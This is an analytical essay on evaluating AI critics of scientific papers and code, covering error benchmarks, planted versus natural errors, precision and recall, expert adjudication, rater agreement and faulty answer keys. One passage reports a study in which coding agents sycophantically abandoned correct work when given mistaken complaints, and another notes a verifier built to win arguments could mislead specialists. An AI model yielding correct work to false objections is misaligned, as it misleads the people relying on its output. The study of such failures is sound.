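*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of real errors in scientific papers. The errors came from preprints that their authors had withdrawn and from PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers. Son and colleagues kept an error only if the paper's authors had admitted it. SPOT contains 91 errors from 83 papers: 37 in equations or proofs, 27 duplicated or manipulated images, 18 inconsistencies in data, and nine of other types.

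The first results were poor. OpenAI's o3 had the highest recall of the ten models, at 21.1%, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 10.1%. Only 6.1% of o3's findings matched a listed error, though some of the others may have been real errors missing from the list.

The overall scores hide large differences between types of error. With four attempts at each paper, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated images but under 5% of the errors in equations and proofs. In a benchmark with only these two types, and three duplicated images for every two equation or proof errors, GPT-4.1 would find at least 26.6% of the errors and o3 only 25.0%, so o3 would lose its lead. Such a mix is realistic, because duplicated images dominated the collection until Son and colleagues removed many of them. SPOT's mix of errors is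 therefore partly the researchers' choice, even though the errors themselves are natural.

A year later, Google researchers reported much higher scores on part of SPOT. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) used only the mathematics and computer science papers with equation or proof errors, which came to 26 papers with 29 errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%) when given each paper in a single prompt. The Paper Assistant Tool, which uses the same model, found 26 (89.7%). It divides a paper into overlapping segments and uses more computing power on the harder ones. It reviews each segment separately with the full paper as context, then combines the reviews and uses Google Search to catch invented references.

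Jayaram and colleagues list o3's 21.1% next to these results, but that figure covers all of SPOT, including the images. They also used a more lenient scoring model, which accepted any logically equivalent description of the error, and one of the researchers checked each of its decisions. They acknowledge that the numbers aren't directly comparable. A fairer comparison is the 62.6% of equation and proof errors that o3 found with four attempts, although the papers and scoring differ there too. With only 29 errors in the sample, the tool's long-run recall could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 96%. Jayaram and colleagues don't report its precision on these papers, so it's unclear how many false alarms a reader would have to sort through.

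Another problem is that the errors were public. Son and colleagues used only recent papers to make it less likely that the models of early 2025 had seen them in training. But a 2026 model could have seen both the papers and the withdrawal notices, and a tool with web search might find a notice. Researchers who plant errors can avoid this problem by making new ones for each test.

Even with these doubts, the results make it hard to argue that critics can find only planted errors. The best system in the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues found 47.3% of the small changes planted in equations, well below the tool's 89.7% on natural errors. The systems and papers were different, and an error that leads to a retraction may be easier to notice than one altered symbol, but natural errors aren't always harder to find than planted ones.

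### Training on planted errors

Developers also use planted errors to train models to notice mistakes. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested whether this would teach models to correct themselves. They tested three small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on two simple tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the worked solutions used for training, they replaced one to four correct steps with wrong ones, each followed by a statement that it was a mistake and then the correct step. They trained the models to produce the statement and the correction, but not the mistake.

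The planted errors closely resembled the models' own. Wu and colleagues collected 100 multiplication errors from each model after training it only on correct solutions. They generated 10,000 planted errors for the same step and looked for an exact match. They found one for 95% to 99% of the models' own errors, depending on the model.

Training on these errors still didn't work well. Google's Gemma recognised 83% of planted errors in multiplication but only 20% of natural ones. In Sudoku, Alibaba's Qwen recognised 94% of planted errors and 8% of natural ones, although Wu and colleagues had checked whether the two kinds of error matched only for multiplication. Qwen did better in multiplication, recognising 78% of natural errors, but it corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of planted ones. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the same wrong step a quarter of the time.

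The planted errors were probably easier to catch because they appeared at random points in a solution. A model's own errors appear where the preceding steps led it to rate the wrong answer as likely, and it may rate that answer just as likely when it checks the step. If so, planted errors can be easier to catch than natural ones even when they match them in type, or digit for digit.

In this experiment, small models checked errors made by nearly identical copies of themselves. A different model might not accept the same wrong answers. CriticGPT, a much larger model, also learned from inserted bugs, and its critiques of naturally occurring bugs still compared well with people's. The result therefore applies more strongly to models that review their own work than to critics in general.

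### Natural errors are a biased sample too

Defenders of planting can reply that natural-error benchmarks contain only errors that someone has found. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 code changes that developers had marked as bug fixes, but kept only 357 bugs, each of which a test could reproduce. SPOT includes only errors that someone had noticed and traced to a specific part of the paper, and that the paper's authors had admitted. Recchia and colleagues set aside 97 of their 319 medical questions because neither clinician had chosen the answer in the official key. These decisions make the labels more reliable, but they also remove errors that are obscure or open to dispute.

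A benchmark built from errors that readers have found can make a critic look better than it is. Suppose a collection of papers contains 60 conspicuous errors and 40 obscure ones, and readers have found 50 of the conspicuous errors and 10 of the obscure ones. A critic that finds 90% of conspicuous errors and 30% of obscure ones will find 45 + 3 = 48 of the 60 errors in the benchmark, a recall of 80%. Across all 100 errors, it will find 54 + 12 = 66, a recall of 66%.

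A test can also underestimate a critic. The papers' authors missed the errors in SPOT before publication, and in many cases so did the journal's reviewers. A critic that misses most of these errors may still catch many of the simpler mistakes in an early draft.

Researchers can plant errors that people tend to miss, but they still have to guess what undiscovered natural errors are like. A useful comparison would test the same critics on planted and natural errors of the same types, in similar papers, and report recall on each separately for every type. If the two recall figures were close for a given type, researchers would have better grounds for relying on planted errors of that type.

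Critics do find real errors that nobody had noticed. Google offered the Paper Assistant Tool to authors preparing papers for two computer science conferences, and it reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. In surveys, 11.6% of 124 respondents at STOC, a theory conference, said it had found errors in their theoretical results that took over an hour to fix. At ICML, a machine learning conference, 35.4% of 733 respondents said the same. The figures for all submissions could be lower, since authors whom the tool had helped may have been more likely to respond. The surveys also don't measure recall, the share of all errors that the tool found, because nobody knows how many it missed.

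## What about the problems a critic reports that are not on the list?

A critic usually reports many more problems than the answer key contains. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. GPT-5.5 caught the most errors, 71, and reported 512 findings in all. Reviewer3 caught the fewest, 30, and reported 125 findings. If each caught error accounts for one finding, GPT-5.5 reported 441 *unlisted findings* and Reviewer3 reported 95.

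A scoring model that has only the answer key can't determine which unlisted problems are false alarms and which are real errors that nobody had recorded, so someone has to check the paper.

Counting unlisted findings as wrong penalizes thorough critics. It would give GPT-5.5 a precision of 14% (71/512) and Reviewer3 24%, and a critic that also reported every real error in the original papers could score even lower. But if unlisted findings are ignored, a critic can invent objections without penalty, and sometimes one will match the list by chance.

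*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) counts every finding that is not on the list as a false alarm, even one that correctly identifies a defect in the original text. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), a study of AI code review, does not report precision because an unmatched comment may be valid.

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) instead use scoring models to put useful comments that miss the listed defect in a separate class. By this measure, 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, although it found only 8.1% of the listed defects. This is fairer to the critic, but the usefulness scores are themselves guesses. One of the three scoring models gave all nine systems tested higher usefulness scores than the other two did.

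### Testing critics on work that is presumed sound

If a piece of work has no errors, every problem a critic reports in it is a false alarm, but such work is hard to find. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, came close by using short answers that a model could check against a few source passages. They changed one fact in the passages before a model answered from them, then gave the answers and the original passages to three judges, each either the same model or a different one. In 14 answers the model had stated the original fact anyway, and none of the judges' 42 verdicts on these reported an error.

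Nobody can vouch for a whole research paper in this way, and even papers that have passed peer review clearly make poor control texts. For *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 published AI papers, and it reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. These reports can't all be counted as false alarms, because the researchers checked 316 of the findings by hand and confirmed 263 (83.2%). Most of the mistakes were minor. The 83.2% may be too high for the whole collection, because the sample came from papers with at least one potentially serious flag and the researchers judged the findings themselves.

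Comparing the number of comments on better and worse papers helps a little in judging whether the comments are right. Nguyen and colleagues judged the quality of machine learning papers by citations, awards and review scores. They found that OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made about 22 comments on a typical low-quality paper and 16 on a high-quality one. The difference suggests that some comments identify real weaknesses, but we can't tell from it how many of the 16 are false.

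*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, April 2026) gives more reason for suspicion. Thelwall asked three models whether about 34,000 articles from eight journals contained "clear errors" in their research methods, and told the models to leave out errors they were unsure about. In every journal, all three still reported clear errors in most of the articles for which they gave a yes-or-no answer. The rate ranged from 58% to almost 100% and depended more on the model than on the journal.

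The models making these claims can't all be right. Of 1,217 articles in the journal *Humanities*, OpenAI's GPT-OSS found no clear errors in 513, while Google's Gemma 3 found none in only 42. Gemma therefore reported clear errors in at least 470 articles where GPT-OSS reported none, and one of the two must be wrong about each of those articles.

Thelwall also checked claims about 30 articles by hand. Some were wrong, and some were correct but minor, such as a missing decimal point. Only two others were plausible, and both were too complex for Thelwall to be sure about. Two in 30 is about 7%, but with so few articles the true share could be from about 1% to 22%, assuming the 30 were typical. Counting minor slips would raise the share, but the prompt had asked about research methods.

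The checker that Bianchi and colleagues built also flagged nearly every paper, and most of its findings proved correct. It used a stronger model, looked only for mistakes with a clear right answer, and used a second model call to filter out false alarms. A checker can therefore flag nearly every paper whether its findings are mostly true or mostly false.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

Even ideal control texts would only show the share of sound work that a critic wrongly flags. The critic's precision also depends on how much of the work it checks is flawed.

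If 5% of 1,000 proofs are flawed, a critic that flags 90% of the flawed proofs and 10% of the sound ones will correctly flag 45 of the 50 flawed proofs and wrongly flag 95 of the 950 sound ones. Only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32%, are correct. The critic is still useful, because a flagged proof is about six times as likely to be flawed as one picked at random, and only five of the 860 unflagged proofs are flawed.

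| Proofs that are flawed | Flawed proofs flagged | Sound proofs flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 32% |
| 5% | 100% | 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 90% | 1% | 83% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% |

Catching every flawed proof would barely raise the share of alarms that are right, while cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would make most of them right. The last row shows that a benchmark can overstate how reliable a critic's alarms are. This critic's alarms would be right 90% of the time on a benchmark where half the proofs are flawed, but 32% of the time on a collection where flaws are rare.

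### Adjudicating a sample of findings

Qualified people can check some of the unlisted findings directly to learn whether they are true. If experts took a random 100 of GPT-5.5's 441 unlisted findings in Litvak's test and confirmed 60, about 265 of the 441 would be true. Adding the 71 planted errors it also reported would give a precision of 336/512, or 66%, instead of the 14% obtained by counting only planted errors as correct. Allowing for sampling error, the precision could be from about 57% to 74%.

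Results from smaller samples are much less certain. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in the author's areas of interest. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five mistakes were real. One was in a paper Castillo-Ramirez had co-written, and the co-author had pointed out the same problem months earlier.

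Five true flags out of five are consistent with a precision well below 100%. If only 55% of the AI's flags were true in the long run, it would still get five in a row right about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so a precision near 55% is hard to rule out. But the result counts against anything much lower. The critic in the proof example, with a precision of 32%, would get five in a row right about 0.3% of the time.

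The five flags say nothing about recall, because Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the papers where it found nothing.

Larger adjudications have shown that answer keys can omit many real errors. Selvam and Ghosh reviewed 25 cases that their automatic labels counted as false positives because a judge had flagged an answer that avoided the planted falsehood. In 22 of them, the judge had found a different, real error, such as crediting a US financial regulator with an accounting rule that the source attributed to another body. Two more were labeling mistakes and one was unclear, so none was a confirmed false alarm. One person adjudicated the cases, and they weren't a random sample, so they don't give a general false-alarm rate.

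*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) started with a key of 391 issues drawn from human reviews of 200 *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program. Eighty software engineers then checked 2,145 comments written by six models, and their checks added 1,114 issues, for a total of 1,505. A critic that found only the added issues would have scored zero for both precision and recall under the original key.

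One round of adjudication doesn't complete a key either. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) report in *CodeReviewBench* that people have reviewed the same 50 pull requests several times, each time finding real issues that the previous pass had missed. Their key listed 136 issues, but they found 41 other concerns that at least three independent families of tools had raised. Many of those they inspected were real bugs, although tools can also share a mistake. At least three entries in the key were wrong or debatable.

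Adjudication is expensive, and it is no more reliable than the experts who do it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) collects expert ratings of AI reviewers' findings on a large scale. Adjudication also can't reveal errors that no critic reported, so researchers have to estimate those by other means. An answer key extended with certain models' findings will tend to favour similar models, because it contains the kinds of errors they notice.

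### Watching what authors do

Authors respond to comments anyway, so researchers can use their responses without paying anyone to adjudicate. OpenAI has done this with the code reviewer it trained for its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, say they were willing to miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They want findings that maximise

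P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

The first term is the chance that the finding is right times what fixing the problem saves. The second is the effort of checking the finding, which always applies because someone has to check it whether it is right or wrong. The last is the further damage from a false alarm, such as lost trust.

Suppose fixing a bug saves 60 minutes, checking the finding takes 10, and a false alarm does harm equal to losing another 5. If p is the chance that the finding is right, it is worth reporting when 60p − 10 − 5(1 − p) is above zero, which happens when p is above 23%. If the fix would save only 5 minutes, the finding isn't worth reporting even if it is certainly right. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about stylistic comments, such as one about a typo in a personal notebook. However, when automated checks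 help train a code-writing model, they prefer to catch as many mistakes as possible and tolerate false alarms.

The formula requires an estimate of how likely a finding is to be right, which is missing for unlisted findings. Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer, with varying amounts of computation, on issues that an earlier model had reported and people had confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious issues, though fewer in code written by Codex than in code written by people. They acknowledge that this test can't show whether new findings are correct without further human input. The test may also overstate the reviewer's ability, since a related model had already found every issue in the set.

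Evidence about new findings came from daily use at OpenAI, where developers changed the code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 53% for pull requests written by people and 46% for those written entirely by Codex.

A code change shows that the author or their coding agent acted on the comment, but not that the comment was right. Authors may make a harmless edit to be done with the review, and Trębacz and colleagues say that Codex often helped with the changes. Coding agents can be too ready to agree. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested five Gemini models with mistaken complaints about correct work. In one set of patch reviews, the models in their standard set-up abandoned correct work in 9% to 28% of cases, depending on the model.

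Developers also leave code alone when the comment is right. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) covers 31,073 comments by the commercial reviewer CodeRabbit that had received a reply. Developers rejected 56.2% of the comments about how the code functioned, but only 35.8% as invalid, a category that includes redundant and out-of-scope suggestions. The remaining rejections had more to do with the developers' intentions and coding practices. Over 90% of CodeRabbit's comments in these projects got no reply.

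These two kinds of error can push the estimate in either direction. Suppose 527 of 1,000 comments were followed by a change. If 90% of those comments and 40% of the others were right, the reviewer's precision would be 66%. If the shares were 60% and 10%, it would be 36%.

Other responses are just as ambiguous. On the public website for OpenAIReview, Nguyen and colleagues found that users had marked as resolved 24% of the comments they liked and 41% of those they disliked, probably because some people used the button to dismiss comments. A model classified 22% of the disliked comments as correct points that the author had dismissed.

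Authors' responses are more useful for comparing tools than for judging single comments. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues used them to score AI reviewers on about 500,000 pull requests, and had experts assess 150 comments without seeing what the developers did. The experts thought 60.7% identified real issues. Across 11 tools, those whose comments developers acted on more often also tended to get better ratings from the experts, with a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean identical rankings. (Two of the researchers work for companies whose tools are in the ranking.) The two rates could still differ a lot for a given tool. The experts judged 75% of Augment's comments to be real issues, while developers acted on 57%. For Qodo, the figures were 36% and 49%. The experts assessed only eight comments from Augment and 14 from Qodo, so chance could explain much of either gap.

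## How reliable are experts as the final judges?

When researchers use adjudication to measure precision, they treat someone's verdict as the truth. But experts misread papers, get tired, defer to colleagues and have opinions about AI, and researchers mostly call them in for the hard cases. How reliable their verdicts are depends a good deal on how researchers organise the work.

### Organising an adjudication

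Judges need to know the specific topic as well as the wider field. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that annotators who specialised in training language models by reinforcement learning were often slower and made more mistakes on reports about retrieval, where a model looks up documents before answering, even though both topics belong to language-model research. In the main study, each specialist therefore wrote questions on subjects where they had already published, and checked the three resulting reports they felt most confident about.

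Judges also shouldn't know who wrote a finding. Someone who distrusts AI may reject a sound criticism, and someone enthusiastic about AI may accept a bad one. Even with the names removed, judges may recognize the AI's findings if they all come in the same tidy format. Researchers can rewrite every finding in one plain style, though this may change what a finding claims.

It also helps if judges commit to a view before reading anyone else's argument. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. For two of the benchmarks, they asked the physicists to outline their own approach to each problem before reading the recorded solution.

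A single question such as "Is this a good criticism?" mixes several judgments. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* gives an example from particle physics, where GPT-5.2 complained that a paper left out details needed to reproduce its analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing, but explained that the research team at CERN keeps them internally and nobody expects the authors to publish them. The criticism is true but unimportant, and a judge can report both only if correctness, importance and evidence are separate questions.

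To find out how often the judges are wrong, researchers can mix in findings whose truth they already know. These hidden findings should include true and false ones in roughly the same proportion as the rest, because a judge who accepts everything would get a perfect score on a set with only true findings.

Researchers also need to set a rule for settling disputes before they see any, or they may be tempted to settle each one in the way that suits their results. On the other four benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues had two reviewers judge 196 of the questions. The reviewers agreed on 140, and a third review settled the other 56. A two-to-one split is weaker evidence than a unanimous verdict, so the answer key should record the split or mark the item as undecided.

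### Forty-five scientists and 2,960 criticisms

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, published in May 2026, follows much of this procedure. In the study, 45 scientists, about half of them faculty members, spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Each scientist worked on papers in their own subfield.

The criticisms came from the papers' official human reviewers and from three AI reviewers, which ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The AI reviewers read the same early manuscripts as the human reviewers. They could also open supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web, except for sites that might hold the published paper or its reviews.

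The scientists rated each criticism in up to three steps. They first marked it as correct or not correct, choosing "not correct" if they had even a slight doubt or if the point was unclear. They then rated the correct criticisms as significant, marginally significant or not significant. For those that were at least marginally significant, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A criticism counted as "fully positive" if it was correct, rated significant and supported by enough evidence.

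Averaged over the papers, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were fully positive, compared with 48.2% for the human reviewer the scientists rated best on each paper. Allowing for chance, the true gap could be from about 3 to 20 percentage points. Claude (53.1%) and Gemini (50.2%) were not clearly different from the best human reviewers. All three models did clearly better than the lowest-rated human reviewers (36.2%).

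| Reviewer | Ratings | Correct | Also significant | Also well evidenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 442 | 384 | 260 | 259 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 475 | 402 | 261 | 260 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 460 | 380 | 249 | 236 |
| Best human reviewer | 1,139 | 1,066 | 570 | 544 |
| Lowest-rated human reviewer | 833 | 716 | 272 | 244 |

Two scientists rated 27 of the papers, so the table counts ratings rather than criticisms. The best human reviewers were correct more often than GPT-5.2 (94% to 87%), but GPT-5.2 leads because the scientists called 68% of its correct criticisms significant, compared with 53% of the humans'.

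Different instructions may explain much of that. The researchers told the AI reviewers to report at most five problems and leave out minor ones, while the human reviewers could write as much as they liked and point out typos. The limit seems more likely to have helped the AI than hurt it, since a critic that reports only its best findings raises its precision, though the study describes the limit as a stricter bar. The best human reviewers received 544 fully positive ratings, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2, so their reviews contained about twice as many useful criticisms, along with more that an author could skip.

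The scientists' overall impressions were also less favourable to the AI than the 60.0% suggests. They judged GPT-5.2's review to be at least as good as the best human review of the same paper 48.6% of the time.

The study was not blind, because the rating sheets labelled the AI reviews as such and the AI's findings had a distinctive layout of claims, quotations and comments. The scientists also had no training session to agree on what counted as "significant". Nobody knows which side this favoured.

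#### What only the AI reviewers noticed

To find out whether the reviewers made the same points, the researchers had GPT-5.4 compare 65,704 pairs of criticisms. They counted two criticisms as similar if both made the same complaint about the same part of a paper. They then corrected the results for the scoring model's mistakes, using the method described earlier for recall on planted errors.

By this measure, 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had raised. The scientists marked 81.8% of these as correct, about the same as the 84.4% for criticisms that a human had also made. The criticisms that only AI reviewers raised were somewhat less likely to be rated fully positive (48.1%, compared with 54.8%). So a criticism's absence from the human reviews is very little reason to think it false.

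The AI reviewers repeated each other far more than the human reviewers did. About 21% of the pairs from two different AI reviewers were similar, compared with about 3% of the pairs from two human reviewers. The human figure is uncertain because the scoring model wrongly matches about 3% of dissimilar pairs. When so few pairs are truly similar, around half of its matches would be false, but this error is much too small to explain the gap. Because the models may share errors, agreement among three AI reviewers is weaker support than three separate opinions.

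Together, the three AI reviewers commented on the parts of the paper that 83% of the human criticisms addressed, but they made the same complaint in only 46% of cases. An author who replaced three human reviewers with three AI ones would lose about half of the humans' specific points.

#### Recurring weaknesses

The scientists also wrote comments, which the researchers sorted into 16 weaknesses and six strengths of the AI reviewers. The most common weakness, with 54 of 260 comments, was not knowing what a field considers normal, as in the CERN example. Another 46 comments were about harsh or out-of-scope demands, 37 about complaints that something was missing when the paper contained it, 28 about repetition among the AI reviewers, and 24 about vague or wordy reviews with no clear recommendation.

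In one case, Claude said that a study of future air pollution in China had failed to correct for a known bias in climate models. The expert replied with the line numbers where the study made the correction. The researchers attribute mistakes like this to an AI reviewer reading more than it can hold in memory, so that it summarises the earlier material and loses details.

Scientists mostly praised the AI reviewers for laborious checking. They commented 45 times on the reviewers' attention to statistics and methods, and 28 times on their reading of the authors' code. One expert admitted to not regularly reading authors' code because it takes too long.

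### Why agreement doesn't prove that experts are right

For the 27 papers with two raters, the scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time. That sounds reassuring, but they marked most criticisms as correct, so they would often have agreed by luck. *Cohen's kappa* is a common way to allow for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

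Here kappa was only 0.28, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 80% of the time. The researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided ratings. It was 0.82, or "almost perfect" on the usual scale.

Both statistics describe the same ratings, and together they can be used to estimate how often the scientists agreed that a criticism was incorrect. If the two raters were equally strict, each rejected about 11% of the criticisms, and both rejected the same 4% or so. In that case, when one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only a little over a third of the time. The scientists agreed much more on which criticisms were correct than on which were incorrect, but measuring false alarms requires identifying the incorrect ones.

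The experts agreed even less about importance, choosing the same rating out of three 59.9% of the time. Some of this disagreement probably comes from real differences in values, which more careful checking wouldn't remove.

Even perfect agreement would not show that the experts were right. Huang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 60.8% for unassisted specialists. If two experts with that accuracy judge the same true-or-false claims and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right on 37% of the claims and both wrong on 15%. They will therefore agree on 52%, and 29% of those shared verdicts will be wrong.

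In practice, experts' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Experts in a field read the same papers and may overlook the same trap, which raises both their agreement and the number of mistakes they share. Huang and colleagues noticed in their pilot that a second annotator from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first. Adding that annotator raised agreement without improving the labels.

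### Judging disputes instead of writing labels

The specialists who scored 60.8% on the hidden test claims were PhD students. They had reason to try hard, because they knew that there were hidden tests and that full pay depended on passing them. Huang and colleagues then gave the same people a different job, in a procedure called *audit-then-score*:

1. The answer key stores a label for each claim, along with the reasons for it.
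2. A verifier checks the claim. If it disagrees with the label, it submits its own verdict and evidence.
3. A specialist compares the two arguments and changes the label only if the verifier's is stronger.
4. The verifier gets its score only after these changes, against the revised key.

After the unassisted round, the specialists went through three rounds of auditing, each with a stronger verifier. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after the first audit, about 86% after the second, and 90.9% after the third. The audits were also fairly quick, together taking 34.5% of the specialists' total time.

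The table below breaks down the hidden claims to show how the verifier's arguments affected the specialists. The numbers of claims are calculated from the published percentages, and the totals match those of the first audit.

| Before the audit | Claims | Specialist right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist and verifier both right | 64 | 64 |
| Only the verifier right | 40 | 32 |
| Only the specialist right | 23 | 19 |
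| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The verifier was right on 104 of the 143 claims, and the specialists were right on 115 after the audit, so they did not simply copy it. They accepted 80% of its valid corrections and rejected most of its mistakes. However, in 4 of 23 cases (17%), they gave up a correct answer because of the verifier. This verifier was meant to be accurate, and one trained to win arguments might mislead specialists more. The audit corrected none of the errors that the specialists and the verifier shared. Some of those errors must have been found later, when stronger verifiers disagreed with the specialists' answers.

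#### How much the 90.9% shows

Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 were planted errors and 23 were true, so calling every claim false would have scored 83.9%. The unassisted specialists scored much lower, presumably because they accepted many plausible falsehoods. The final score of 90.9% is about thirty points above theirs, but only seven points above the score for calling every claim false.

The specialists' accuracy here also can't be applied directly to ordinary claims. They ended with 13 mistakes. If all 13 were planted errors that they had accepted, they were right about every true claim and 89% of the false ones. If all 13 were true claims that they had rejected, they were right about every false claim but only 43% of the true ones. According to the benchmark's labels, about 73% of the claims without planted errors were true. With that mix, the specialists' accuracy could range from 59%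 to 97%. The high end seems more plausible because the specialists had started out too trusting, but knowing the actual figure would require separate results for true and false claims.

The design also does not show why accuracy rose. The specialists saw the verifiers' evidence, but they also rechecked the same claims several times and got to know the literature. A comparison group that rechecked its labels without any AI arguments would have shown how much rechecking alone improves accuracy.

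Repeated audits can make a good key worse. Suppose a key has 1,000 labels, of which 900 are right, and a verifier judges both right and wrong labels with 85% accuracy. It will challenge 135 of the right labels and 85 of the wrong ones. If the specialists respond as they did in the first audit, they will make about 23 right labels wrong and correct 68 wrong ones, which is a clear improvement. But if 980 labels are already right, the same verifier will challenge 147 right labels and only 17 wrong ones. The specialists will then make about 26 right labels wrong and correct about 14 wrong ones.

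Huang and colleagues plan to open new audits only when a verifier does better than the current key on the hidden claims. They give cost as the reason, but the rule also guards against this kind of damage. They also tried a stricter policy, changing a label only if a human and an AI auditor both agreed. This raised accuracy from 86% to 88% in one round but lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% in the next, so it blocked good changes as well as bad ones.

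The key may also drift towards the verifiers that helped revise it. Two of the three used in the audits were versions of DeepFact-Eval, which Huang and colleagues built. On the finished benchmark, DeepFact-Eval scored 83.4% and its closest competitor 69.1%. Its own arguments had changed some of the labels it matched, though it may well be the better verifier. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the risk of drift, publish numbered versions of the key with a record of changes, and plan a new expert check whenever the changes exceed 5% of the labels.

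### What a faulty key does to scores

On true-or-false questions, a model gets a point when it and the key are both right, and also when both are wrong. If a is the model's true accuracy, e is the share of wrong labels and the two kinds of error are independent, then

expected score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If 8% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 92%, and a model that is right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 87.8%. Both look worse than they are, and the gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 4.2. Wrong labels multiply the gap between two models by 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong. If 39.2% of the labels were wrong, as the unassisted specialists' were on the hidden claims, a 5-point gap would shrink to about 1 point, and a benchmark would need thousands of questions to detect the difference.

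If the errors are not independent, a model that shares the key's mistakes can outscore a perfect one. The 95%-accurate model could score anywhere from 87%, if it made none of the key's mistakes, to 97%, if it made no others. On a key with 8% errors, a score well above 92% therefore suggests that the model has the same misconceptions as the people who wrote the key, or has seen their answers.

### When the model was right and the key was wrong

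Strong models now expose errors in answer keys that experts wrote with some care. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems and solutions, and would typically need up to a day to solve one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to fail several. When the specialists rechecked these, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Its final score was 49 out of 50. Chandra and colleagues don't say how many solutions needed correcting, but each error, if left uncorrected, would have lowered Astra's score by two percentage points.

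Rechecking only the answers that look wrong can raise a model's score but never lower it, because answers that match a faulty key stay marked as correct. This matters less here than on a multiple-choice test because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess. If a physicist and a model arrive at the same number, both are probably right unless they made the same mistake. Google's Gemini and the open model GLM did make the same mistake on a four-dimensional problem, where both used formulas from a paper about five dimensions. Some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes a shared mistake a little more likely.

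Ansari and colleagues found far more errors in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts in many fields. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol up to five attempts at each of its 202 text-only physics questions, and it failed 98. Physics PhD students examined the failures and concluded that the question or the recorded answer was faulty in 86 cases, the grading program had rejected a correct answer in four, and the model was wrong in eight. In one question about the apparent angles between stars, the recorded solution had the right formula but a mistake in the final arithmetic.

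When Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 faulty questions, the model's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Most of that rise comes from deleting questions the model had failed. If it had scored zero on all 86, deleting them would have raised its score from 47.3% to 82% with no new correct answers. The higher score is therefore only as reliable as the judgments that those questions were faulty.

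The reviewers who gave those verdicts saw the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review, so they may have been open to persuasion in the same way as the specialists in the DeepFact study. Two reviewers examined 84 of the 98 questions and disagreed on 24. In 13 of those disagreements, one blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the model. Even if the model was at fault in all 13, at least 73 of the 98 questions would still be faulty, so the main conclusion seems to hold. An earlier audit by the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

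In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, including those that models had answered "correctly". Outside experts judged each question and answer, models made eight attempts at it, and an internal team decided whether to keep it. For questions that needed repair, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and the internal team chose between them or combined them.

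They kept 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143. They left the remaining 689 undecided, recording the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who might resolve it. Some revisions corrected only the wording or the worked solution, not the recorded answer. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam. More than a quarter of the questions still have no trustworthy answer, but marking them as undecided makes the answer key more useful than guessing would.

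### When the dispute is about the standard

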